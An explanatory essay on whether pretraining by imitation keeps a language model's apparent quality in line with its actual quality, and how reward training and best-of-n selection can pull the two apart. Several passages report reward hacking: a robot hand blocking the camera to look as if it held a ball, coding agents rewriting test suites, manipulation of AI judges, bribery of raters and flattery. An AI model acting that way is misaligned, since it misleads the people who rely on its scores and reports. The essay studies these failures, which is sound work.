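# Whether imitation pretraining makes a language model's apparent quality track its actual quality, and what reward optimisation does to this

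## Apparent quality, actual quality and how models are trained

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers train it in two broad steps. The first, pretraining, trains it to predict a very large body of mostly human writing. The second trains it further so that its outputs score well on some reward, such as the approval of human raters or a set of automatic tests. These rewards measure only part of what matters, since an answer can read well but be wrong, and a program can pass its tests but fail in use. People who rely on a model without checking everything it produces therefore have a practical reason to care whether outputs that look good also tend to be good, and how each training step affects that tendency.

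### Two scores for every output

An output's apparent quality, s, is the score it gets from a person or program that grades it with limited time and knowledge. Its actual quality, q, is how good it proves to be after a full check against what the user wanted. The link between the two is the expected value of q at a given s, written E[q | s], over a stated set of outputs. Where E[q | s] rises steeply, outputs with higher scores are much better on average. Where it is flat, a higher score doesn't predict higher actual quality, and where it falls, outputs with higher scores are worse on average.

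Online product ratings are an everyday case, with stars as s and laboratory tests as q. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016), in *Navigating by the stars*, compared the average user ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with the scores of Consumer Reports, an American magazine that tests products. The two barely matched. The higher-rated of two products did better in the tests only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, according to CU Boulder's *Consumers' trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016). Ratings also did not predict resale prices, and shoppers tended to rate expensive products and premium brands more highly even when the tested quality was the same. Köcher and Köcher (2018), in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, found the same weak match. Laboratory tests are not a perfect q either, since buyers may care about things the tests don't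 measure, so part of the mismatch may come from the tests rather than the ratings.

The link between apparent and actual quality is a property of a set of outputs, so it can change when the set changes. As an invented example, suppose that 100 products have 4.8 stars and 80 of them are sound. A buyer who picks one at random has an 80% chance of getting a sound product. If the makers of 60 shoddy products then buy enough five-star reviews to reach 4.8 as well, the chance drops to 50%, even though no honest reviewer has changed their habits and no product has got worse. A slower drift in ratings has a similar effect. Researchers at Stanford and at ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, compared the stars with the text in over five million reviews. ZEW's *More High-Star Ratings in Product Reviews* reports that the stars went up over the years while the quality described in the text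 stayed level, so a given number of stars came to indicate lower quality.

The set of outputs being judged depends on the language model, the prompts and the training so far. A link between apparent and actual quality measured before a round of training may therefore not hold after it.

### From predicting text to earning reward

Pretraining works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token given a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Over enough text, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows the preceding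 text. The result is a base model, which can generate text resembling its training text by drawing tokens from its probabilities one after another.

This loss doesn't measure truth or usefulness. It is lower for a false sentence that people often write than for a true one that hardly anybody writes. Nobody grades the model's outputs at this stage, so human judgement affects training only indirectly, through what people chose to write and which documents the developers kept.

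Supervised fine-tuning comes next. It uses the same loss on a much smaller collection of example answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) followed a typical sequence in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They started from pretrained models in OpenAI's GPT-3 series and trained them for two passes over answers that people had written for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model for following instructions. The writers' opinions about what makes a good answer shape such examples, but the model is still imitating, and nobody is scoring what it writes.

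A grader's opinion, in the stricter sense of a verdict on the model's own outputs, first enters training with the reward model. Graders see two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices, so that it gives each answer a single score, r. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a grader prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*). If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted probability that the grader prefers A is about 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. These predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them. This is why Gao and colleagues recentred their reward models before comparing them.

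Training uses a reward model because some qualities take people too long to judge. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, from OpenAI, gives the examples of how helpful a response is and how factually accurate a claim is, which people can judge only by checking carefully. A reward model returns its estimate at once and as often as training requires. Its score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the real goal.

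In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring answers and lowers that of the rest, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Some developers replace the human graders with another AI model. This makes comparisons cheaper, but Wang and colleagues note that the reward then has the same blind spots as the judging model. Either way, training raises the predicted value of s. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model is at best correlated with how well the system serves its users.

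For mathematics and programming, developers can often use a checked reward, which comes from a program that tests the output instead of from anyone's opinion of it. The program might run unit tests on code or compare a final answer with a known one. This reward is also an s, not a q, because the program checks only what somebody wrote it to check. For example, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation if both reach the same number.

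### Measuring how far training has moved a model

Reward training changes the probabilities of a model's outputs, and researchers usually measure the size of the change as a KL divergence. The KL divergence from the starting model π₀ to the changed model π is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y sampled from π, and its unit is the nat. It is zero if nothing has changed. If a filter keeps only a class of outputs that π₀ produces half the time, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If π₀ produces the class 1% of the time, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

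Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to push a proxy reward, and it leaves the model's parameters alone. The developer draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The textbook formula for the resulting shift is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula for the divergence follows from ranking all possible outputs by proxy reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The rank u of a single draw is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the highest of n draws has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, or ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. Since the average of ln u is −1/n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This gives about 1.84 nats for n = 16 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Reaching 10 nats takes roughly 60,000 draws per prompt, so developers turn to reinforcement learning for stronger optimisation.

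Many papers treated the formula for best-of-n's divergence as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula's value increases without limit as n grows. The formula is close to the true value when n draws are unlikely to contain the same output twice, which is the case for long answers and moderate n but not for yes-or-no questions.

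KL divergence is the usual but rough measure of optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training pushes up the proxy reward. A model can change a lot in ways that have nothing to do with the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, and they advise against using it to compare different methods.

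The two methods also differ in how they can affect the link between apparent and actual quality. For a given prompt, best-of-n selects only on the proxy reward, s. It cannot favour worse outputs among those with the same s, so E[q | s] stays the same at every score, and only the distribution of scores changes. Best-of-n can therefore fail to improve actual quality only by reaching scores where E[q | s] was already flat or falling. Reinforcement learning does not in general keep E[q | s] fixed, because it changes the model's parameters, and the new model may earn a high score with a different kind of answer than the original model did.

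### Goodhart's law

The general worry about proxies is known as Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any pattern found in statistics tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". A later and more popular wording is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Both versions group together failures with different causes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types.

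- Regressional: whoever selects on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone, to borrow the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), ends up with a team that is taller than it is good.
- Extremal: selection reaches a region where the old relation no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low beyond its design limit, and from there on its readings are a poor guide to storm damage.
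- Causal: someone intervenes on the measure, or on something that connects it to the goal, and the intervention itself breaks the relation. A teacher who alters the grades has raised the measure without teaching anybody anything.
- Adversarial: other agents with goals of their own exploit the measure. In a story from colonial India that may be legend, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

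The regressional kind has a simple formula for the link. Suppose that s equals q plus an independent error with mean zero, and that both q and the error are normally distributed. Then E[q | s] is a straight line with slope Var(q)/(Var(q) + Var(error)). If quality and error have equal variance, the slope is one half, so an output that scores two points above average is on average one point better. If both variances are 1, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 outputs raises s by about 2.5 points on average and q by about 1.25. Under these assumptions, a higher score always means higher expected quality.

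This reassurance depends on how the error is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same proxy, a sum of goal and error. They show that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between proxy and goal turns negative among the top scores. Very high scores then come mostly from very large errors. Whether a grader's mistakes are frequent and mild or rare and enormous therefore matters at least as much as their average size.

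Answer length shows how two of the other kinds could arise in a reward model. For the extremal kind, Gao and colleagues imagine training data in which longer answers are always better. The reward model learns to score length highly, and optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer improves quality. In the causal kind, length and quality may go together only because informative answers tend to be long, so padding an answer raises its score without adding information. Gao and colleagues thought the extremal kind was the most likely reason that quality first rose and then fell under optimisation in their experiments. They did not expect the adversarial kind, because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. That judgement is now out of date, as the patterns that Wang and colleagues catalogue in 2026 include the manipulation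 of AI judges and the rewriting of test suites by coding agents.

Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while actual quality falls. It resembles overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, but writers disagree on how similar the two are. Lambert describes overfitting as a gap between results on two samples using the same measure, whereas in over-optimisation the model really does improve on the measure, but the measure is the wrong one. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. The distinction matters in practice for the link between apparent and actual quality, because more examples from the same grader can cure overfitting but cannot correct a mistake that the grader makes every time.

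People who accept these definitions still disagree about how training affects the link between apparent and actual quality. Some think imitation preserves the link found in human text, so that if a model stays close to that text, its good-looking outputs are good about as often as equally good-looking human writing. Others are more sceptical of pretraining and think prediction reproduces the outward marks of quality, such as fluency and confidence, without ensuring the knowledge or care that usually produces them in human work. Still others think the main danger is the reward, because the harder training optimises any proxy for the goal, the more appearance and quality diverge, however well they matched at first.

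## The view that imitation keeps appearance and quality together

Someone who has bought many books online knows roughly how often a book rated 4.8 stars turns out to be good. Johnston (2022), in *When can a mimic surprise you?*, argues that this knowledge can carry over to books written by a language model. If the model has learned the distribution of human books well enough, its books that would earn 4.8 stars are good at the same rate as human books with 4.8 stars. A developer can then train it to write only 4.8-star books, and the share of good ones will be what the reader expects. In terms of s and q, the claim is that E[q | s] is the same for the model's outputs as for human texts, and that the right kind of reward training raises s without changing E[q | s]. Johnston offers this as a possible answer to the worry that training an AI system on something easy to measure will lose the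 harder-to-measure thing behind it.

### From a reader's forecasts to a model's outputs

Johnston uses the term *mimic* for a program that, like a base model, writes by sampling from its own predictions. He compares it with an operator, someone who has read some of the same human texts and can forecast what the next one will be like. The operator is skilled but not superhuman, and there is plenty she can't predict.

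The argument connects the two through a theorem about Bayesian forecasters. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a probability for every possible course of events and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as data come in. Two such forecasters who watch the same sequence for long enough end up making almost the same predictions, even if their initial predictions were very different. Mathematicians call this the merging of opinions.

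In an invented example, two forecasters predict the tosses of a bent coin. One starts out thinking that every bias is equally likely. The other leans towards a fair coin, as if she had already seen it land ten times on each side. After 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, the first puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 70.0% and the second at 69.6%. A third forecaster, who was certain from the start that the coin was fair, still says 50%, and more tosses won't change his mind. His certainty breaks the theorem's main condition, shared support, which requires that neither of two forecasters gives zero probability to long-run outcomes that the other considers possible.

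In Johnston's argument, the operator and the model are the two forecasters, and human writing is the data. Once their predictions have merged, the operator can expect the same of the model's next text as she does of the next human text, because the model writes by drawing from its predictions. Johnston calls this synchronisation.

The theorem guarantees only eventual agreement, with no bound on how much text is enough, and Johnston admits that he has little idea how fast an operator and a real model would converge. Shared support is also hard to check, because we have no list of what a person or a neural network has ruled out. Different features may also converge at different speeds. Johnston warns that a model might become very predictable in what users ask of it while staying unpredictable in ways that matter for safety. Something similar could happen with apparent and actual quality, because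 a reader sees how good every text looks but learns how good it is only when she checks. Her estimate of E[q | s] therefore rests on far fewer cases than her sense of how texts usually look.

An operator who could predict every word of a good book wouldn't need a model to write it. In practice, she tracks a few coarse features, such as each book's genre and whether she enjoyed it, while the model has learned from the full texts. Her forecasts therefore converge only on the average of the model's forecasts over all the full texts that fit the features she saw. She is right on average, but the model uses the actual texts and may predict something quite different in a particular case.

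This difference disappears if the sequence is exchangeable, which means that shuffling the books would not change the probabilities. Only long-run frequencies matter in such a sequence, and a reader who has tallied enough books knows the frequencies of her features about as well as the model does. But order matters when people use language models, because the answer depends on the prompt that precedes it. A prompt full of careless mistakes, for instance, may make a careless continuation more likely. The reader then has to know how often books live up to their ratings in that kind of context, not just in general.

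### What penalised reward training converges to

Sampling from a base model gives texts of every quality. To get only those that look good, the developer has to change the distribution of s without disturbing the relation between s and q, and plain reward maximisation doesn't reliably do this. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the distribution with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output. An ideally trained model would produce only that output, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen milder versions of this collapse in translation, summarisation and story generation, where the texts became less fluent and less varied.

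The usual remedy is a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. Training then maximises

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − b·KL(π‖π₀),

where r(y) is the reward for output y, b is the weight of the penalty, and π₀ is again the starting model. This problem has an exact solution. Writing the divergence as a sum over outputs gives

J(π) = Σ π(y)·[r(y) − b·ln(π(y)/π₀(y))].

Since r(y) equals b·ln(exp(r(y)/b)), the two terms in the bracket combine into −b·ln[π(y) / (π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/b))]. Now let Z be the sum of π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/b) over all outputs, and define a new distribution

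π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/b) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With π* in place, the objective becomes

J(π) = b·ln Z − b·KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*. Under the penalty, the best model's probability for each output is therefore the old probability multiplied by exp(r/b), up to a constant. Korbak and colleagues prove this with b set to 1, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a proof with the weight written out.

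Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and exp(r/b) as the evidence from the reward. Suppose r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and b is 1. If the old model writes two texts equally often, one with a 90% chance of being inoffensive and the other with a 30% chance, the new model writes the first three times as often as the second. A larger weight b makes the reward count as weaker evidence, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise says that a strong penalty makes for a modest update.

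A yes-or-no reward multiplies the probability of every rewarded output by the same factor. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never curse. In the strict version, texts with curse words get probability zero and all other texts keep their old proportions. This is ordinary conditioning, and sampling from the old model and discarding every text with a curse word would give the same distribution. A milder yes-or-no reward moves the model part of the way towards that distribution.

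In a similar example for quality, again with invented numbers, a base model writes 1,000 answers. Of these, 200 look good, and 160 of those (80%) are correct. Of the other 800, 240 (30%) are correct, so overall accuracy is 40%. The developer gives a reward of 1 to answers that look good and 0 to the rest, with b = 0.5. Each good-looking answer gets a multiplier of exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, and the others keep a multiplier of 1. The good-looking answers then have a total weight of about 1,478 against 800 for the rest, so they make up about 65% of what the model writes. Overall accuracy rises to 0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 30%, or about 62%.

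| Penalty weight b | Answers that look good | Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of good-looking answers | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 40% | 80% | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 80% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 62% | 80% | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 93% | 77% | 80% | 1.27 |
| Full conditioning | 100% | 80% | 80% | 1.61 |

Accuracy among the good-looking answers stays at 80% because the multiplier is the same for correct and incorrect ones. With a graded reward that depends on the output only through s, the multiplier is also the same for correct and incorrect answers that share a value of s. The ideal solution of the penalised problem therefore leaves E[q | s] fixed, as best-of-n sampling does.

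This kind of training preserves the link between appearance and quality, whether that link is good or bad. If only 40 of the 200 good-looking answers were correct and the other 800 answers were unchanged, the same reward would lower overall accuracy from 28% towards 20%.

### Controlling a text and controlling the world

So far the reward has depended only on the text. But people usually want a text to have an effect, such as entertaining or teaching a reader. The writing influences these effects but doesn't fully determine them. In Johnston's example, a reader with a stressful job may not enjoy even a good book on some days. Johnston thinks his argument can fail badly when the reward depends on such effects.

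Suppose the reward is 0 when the effect occurs and minus infinity when it doesn't. Any text with any chance of failing then has an expected reward of minus infinity, so the optimum gives it probability zero. This leaves only the texts that produce the effect every time, which Johnston calls the forcing set. The trained model samples from its original distribution restricted to this set, and texts in the forcing set can be very different from those that usually succeed.

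Johnston imagines a developer who wants books that persuade a randomly chosen person of their main claim. At first, about 1% of attempts succeed, and the successful books cover many topics. After training, readers almost always agree with the main claim, because every book argues that the sky is blue.

Suppose the original model writes 100,000 books, each goes to one reader, and 1,000 readers are persuaded. Five of the books argue that the sky is blue and would persuade any reader. They account for only 0.5% of the successes, but they are the whole forcing set, so training leaves only those five. A reader who knows what persuasive books are normally like would not have predicted this.

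A different reward would keep the model predictable. If the developer could estimate each book's chance of success, p, and used ln p as the reward with b = 1, the multiplier would be exp(ln p) = p. The optimum would then be exactly the distribution of books given that they had persuaded someone, including their normal variety. But these books would persuade only about 1.5% of new readers, barely more than before, because most books that persuaded one reader did so partly by luck. In this example, the developer cannot get books that both resemble ordinary persuasive ones and reliably persuade.

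The conflict is small when the text nearly determines the effect. Johnston shows that if the forcing set accounts for more than 1 − ε of the natural successes, the probability of any event under the trained distribution is within 2ε of its probability under the distribution of successful texts. If ε is 0.02, the difference is less than four percentage points. He suggests estimating the forcing set's share of successes to measure how prone a goal is to Goodhart failures.

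A reward model's score depends only on the text, so it falls on the safe side of this distinction. Human approval is less clear, because it depends partly on who is judging. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which pairs of annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time. A developer who trained a model hard for every grader's approval could get answers that nobody objects to but that aren't necessarily correct.

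### Testing the argument

Johnston gave the main claim a 45% chance of being roughly true. He expected it almost never to hold in every detail, and he warned that his estimate could change sharply at short notice. He also mentioned some evidence against it. Researchers had pretrained models on synthetic text, or even nonsense, and still got good results on later tasks, which suggests that a model can be useful without matching human writing closely. Johnston gave this little weight next to the fact that people could ask GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a question and get a sensible answer.

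Johnston also proposed a test in which volunteers would label human texts and model texts, for instance as good or bad. Researchers would then train one classifier on the labelled human texts and another on the labelled model texts, and try both on model texts that neither had seen. If the model is a good mimic, the features that separate good from bad human writing should also separate good from bad model writing, so the classifier trained on human texts should do almost as well as the one trained on model texts. His theory predicts that the gap between the two classifiers shrinks as models get better at imitation.

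*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests a related but different relation, calibration over meanings. If 70% of a model's answers to a question mean the same thing, that answer should be right about 70% of the time. The experiments covered Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Further training could make models overconfident, which the paper says is to be expected when training maximises a reward. Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering.

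These results support part of Johnston's view, since pretraining alone produced a reliable relation between how often a model gives an answer and how often that answer is right. However, a reader usually sees only one answer and judges it by how it looks, without knowing how often the model would repeat it. A calibrated model can still write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Small models were also well calibrated, which makes it hard to see the trend Johnston predicted, in which better imitation brings closer agreement between appearance and quality. The failure with step-by-step reasoning matters in practice because people now rely on such reasoning for many of the hardest tasks.

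### The robot hand and the language model

Zack M. Davis makes a less mathematical case for imitation in his dialogues between two invented characters, the optimist Simplicia and the pessimist Doomimir. Simplicia starts from a well-known failure of training on human judgements. In a 2017 experiment, researchers asked people to choose between examples of a robot hand's behaviour, fitted a reward model to their choices and trained the hand to score well on it. The hand learned to place itself between a ball and the camera so that it looked as if it were holding the ball. Simplicia accepts that this was a real problem and would get worse with more capable systems. She says she would be very nervous if developers were building powerful AI by reinforcement learning alone.

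She thinks language models are different because they get their abilities differently. The robot hand's training started without any information about how people pick things up, and any movement that earned the reward counted equally. A language model has already learned how people answer questions and carry out tasks from an enormous amount of human writing. Reward training then adjusts this behaviour and penalises the model for moving far from where it started.

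Simplicia's main illustration is bribery. When she asks GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, how an AI system might get higher ratings, offering the raters incentives comes seventh in a list of eight. The model can describe the strategy, but it doesn't try to bribe anyone when it answers ordinary questions. She says this is because the model draws on the reasoning in its training text and isn't itself planning to maximise reward. She adds that a model that spontaneously offered bribes would have a large KL divergence from the starting model. If a base model offered a bribe once in a million answers, a model that always did so would diverge from it by ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats. With a penalty weight of b = 0.1, however, that would reduce the reward by only 1.4 points, so the protection depends on the weight and on how much bribery would raise the raters' scores.

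Simplicia expects some flattery, because a model rewarded for what raters like to hear will say more of it. She regards this as a real but manageable problem. Doomimir replies that learning from the internet may make it easier for a model to exploit raters' predictable mistakes.

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a later dialogue, Simplicia argues that training data can determine the intended behaviour more firmly than sceptics expect. Her example is a small network that learns addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2. After training on only some of the sums, it also solves the rest, and researchers who examined its internal workings found that it places the numbers on a circle and uses their positions to work out the answer. She also cites an experiment on handwritten digits in which networks still learned well from twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as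 the correct label was slightly more common than any particular wrong one. She suggests that, if this extends to human ratings, biased ratings might do no worse than slightly reduce performance.

I expect the comparison with digits to hold only for some kinds of mistake. Random labels are spread over the wrong digits and partly cancel out, but if graders all prefer a confident wrong answer, that answer becomes the most common label. Her argument also depends on pretraining supplying most of a model's abilities. Developers have used much more reinforcement learning since GPT-4, and the more a model learns from reward, the more its situation resembles that of the robot hand.

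Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, gives a narrower reason for thinking imitation safer. He argues that an imitating model won't deliberately do things that the people it imitates wouldn't do, whereas a model trained with RLHF may find very creative ways to get reward, some of them harmful. He doesn't think others usually have this reason in mind. They seem to expect RLHF to make a model more likely to deceive its developers or to generalise badly in other ways, and Christiano says he doesn't know a precise argument for that.

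Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply a similar argument to the most extreme case. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. An AI system that did both would be easy to tell apart from a human, so it would be a very poor imitation, whereas advanced imitators should imitate well. Most of the objections Cohen and Hutter answer involve part of the imitator acquiring its own goals and taking over its behaviour.

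Little about everyday quality follows from either argument. People regularly write confident mistakes, padded reports and reviews of books they haven't finished, and a faithful imitator will do the same. On this reasoning, imitation rules out only ways of looking good that no human writer would use. That still matters for the link between apparent and actual quality, because experience with human writing prepares readers for human tricks but not for new ones.

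### What the view assumes

The view assumes that the apparent quality of human text is a useful guide to its actual quality. Where human appearances mislead, as star ratings often do, a perfect imitator will mislead in the same way. The reader also has to know how reliable a guide appearance is in the kind of text she is asking for, since reading many novels doesn't teach her how often a convincing proof is correct.

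Scores have to stay in a range where people have experience. The formula for the optimum is safe with a yes-or-no reward because the multiplier has a ceiling, but an unusually high score can get a very large multiplier. Suppose that nearly all outputs score 0 and one in a million scores 10. With b = 0.5, the multiplier for a score of 10 is exp(20), or about 485 million, and the trained model produces outputs with that score more than 99% of the time. E[q | s] hasn't changed at any score, but nearly all the model's outputs now have a score that was too rare for anyone to know what E[q | s] was there.

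Actual training also has to come close to the ideal solution. Korbak and colleagues note that the model may be unable to represent the target distribution exactly, whatever its parameters. They also concede that their account doesn't explain why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early.

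Developers must also want to keep the model close to human text. In one scenario Johnston considers, a model that moves too far from it loses its general abilities, or starts producing results that nobody wants, before it becomes dangerous, so developers hold it back for their own reasons. In another, moving further keeps improving the results they care about, which gives them a motive to weaken the penalty, and safety conflicts with performance. Johnston found only very weak evidence either way, mostly from systems far less capable than current ones.

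The most demanding assumption is that pretraining teaches the model how quality goes with appearance, as well as how good texts look. The example of the 1,000 answers assumed that 80% of the good-looking answers were correct. The mathematics of the penalty doesn't imply this figure, and the merging of opinions guarantees it only if the model has learned human writing well enough to get the hidden differences right too. A model could match human books in style, length and the share that would earn 4.8 stars, while a smaller share of its 4.8-star books were good.

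## The view that prediction reproduces appearance without securing quality

Sceptics of pretraining think it normally produces text that looks better than it is. The model is trained to predict what people wrote, and false sentences count as much as true ones. Much of that writing was meant to impress. A model that can't predict everything will also learn the style of good writing before the knowledge behind it, because style is easier to predict. If this is right, the gap between apparent and actual quality exists in the base model, before any developer has applied a reward.

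### Falsehoods that people often write

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test of the point about false sentences, gives two reasons why a language model might answer falsely. The model may have learned its training text poorly, as when GPT-3 got a multiplication wrong. Or the false answer may be common in that text, in which case better learning makes the model more likely to repeat it. "Imitative falsehood" is the paper's term for a false answer that the training text makes likely.

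TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, on subjects from health and law to conspiracy theories. The set is deliberately hard, as 437 of the questions were selected because GPT-3 didn't reliably get them right. The best model tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

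Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. For example, the smallest GPT-3's answer to what happens if you smash a mirror was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck. The table shows the results for four sizes of GPT-3 with an ordinary question-answering prompt. The last column is the fourth divided by the third.

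| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative | Share of informative answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |

Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" and irrelevant truths both passed. The small models gave many such answers, which accounts for the whole decline in truthfulness with model size. About one in five informative answers was true at every size. The larger models were therefore no worse informed than the small ones, but they produced more text that looked like a proper answer without being more likely to be right.

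The wording of the questions doesn't seem to be the cause. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, truthfulness rose with model size. The original result is a problem for only part of the case for imitation. Johnston's argument implies that a model inherits whatever link between apparent and actual quality exists in human text, and people who write about broken mirrors often repeat the superstition. The person who scored 94% could look things up, which is different from writing what people usually write.

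Models released soon afterwards did better, and on a multiple-choice version truthfulness began to rise again at the largest sizes. Most of these models did not rely on prediction alone. OpenAI had fine-tuned InstructGPT on human preferences and given WebGPT a browser, and Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for honest answers. Without that training, the truthfulness of Anthropic's model still fell with size. The exception was Gopher, whose developers had filtered its pretraining text more heavily for quality. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4* (2023), the base version of GPT-4 was only slightly more truthful on these questions than GPT-3.5, but after RLHF it was much more truthful than GPT-3.5. In this case prediction alone did little to improve truthfulness and reward training helped, although many people expect reward training to separate appearance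 from quality. Current models are harder to judge on this test because the questions and answers have been public for years and may be in their training text.

### Text written to be judged

The wish for approval shaped a good deal of the human writing that language models learn from. Job applicants, advertisers and press officers write for readers who have little time to check their claims. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that students sometimes bluff in written exams, giving plausible answers when they don't know the right ones. A model trained on such texts learns how people write when they are bluffing as well as when they know the subject.

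That alone doesn't defeat the case for imitation, since readers have seen many advertisements and know roughly how far to trust them. The problem is with features that readers trust because they normally take work to produce, such as a result given to two decimal places, which suggests that someone measured it. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, notes that the text on the internet includes the results sections of scientific papers, news reports of what happened on a particular day, and writing that people crafted over hours or days. A model can learn the form of a results section, but it hasn't run the experiment. If it has to continue a paper about an unfamiliar drug trial, the best it can do is write a number of a likely size with the usual precision. The two decimal places then appear as often as in human papers but no longer indicate a measurement.

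### Style before substance

There is reason to expect a model to learn style before facts, because style lowers the loss on far more tokens. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that matching the tone of reference works lowers the loss by 0.01 nats per token, or 10,000 nats over a million tokens. Learning one person's birthday lowers the total loss by at most ln 365, or about 5.9 nats, each time the text mentions it. A model with limited capacity or training therefore gains far more from learning the tone.

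In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found a large gap between style and knowledge in a related setting. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. The workers rated around 70% of the imitation models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

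However, this fine-tuning lowered scores on Natural Questions, a set of questions about facts found in Wikipedia. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fell from 20 to 15 and the 7-billion-parameter model from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31. The same training made the style match ChatGPT's almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. When asked to compare two methods of reinforcement learning, the best imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. When GPT-4 replaced the crowd workers as judge, its ratings showed the same trends.

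Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models on another model's outputs, which limits what their results can show about pretraining on human text. The fine-tuning data was roughly a thousand times smaller than a pretraining corpus, enough to teach a manner of writing but not much about the world. ChatGPT also had more knowledge than the models that copied it. The paper mentions the worry that training a model on answers it has no basis for teaches it to guess. Pretraining has the same problem, since human writers also have knowledge that a model lacks, but it supplies far more text from which the model can learn it.

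Two other results in the paper favour imitation. Larger base models improved both the ratings and the factual scores. About 6,000 examples aimed specifically at Natural Questions also raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on that benchmark from 20 to 27, so enough relevant text did improve factual knowledge. The ratings and the factual scores came from different prompts, so the experiment didn't measure E[q | s] on one set of answers. It does show that people without special expertise can start to rate a model much more highly while its factual knowledge stays level or falls.

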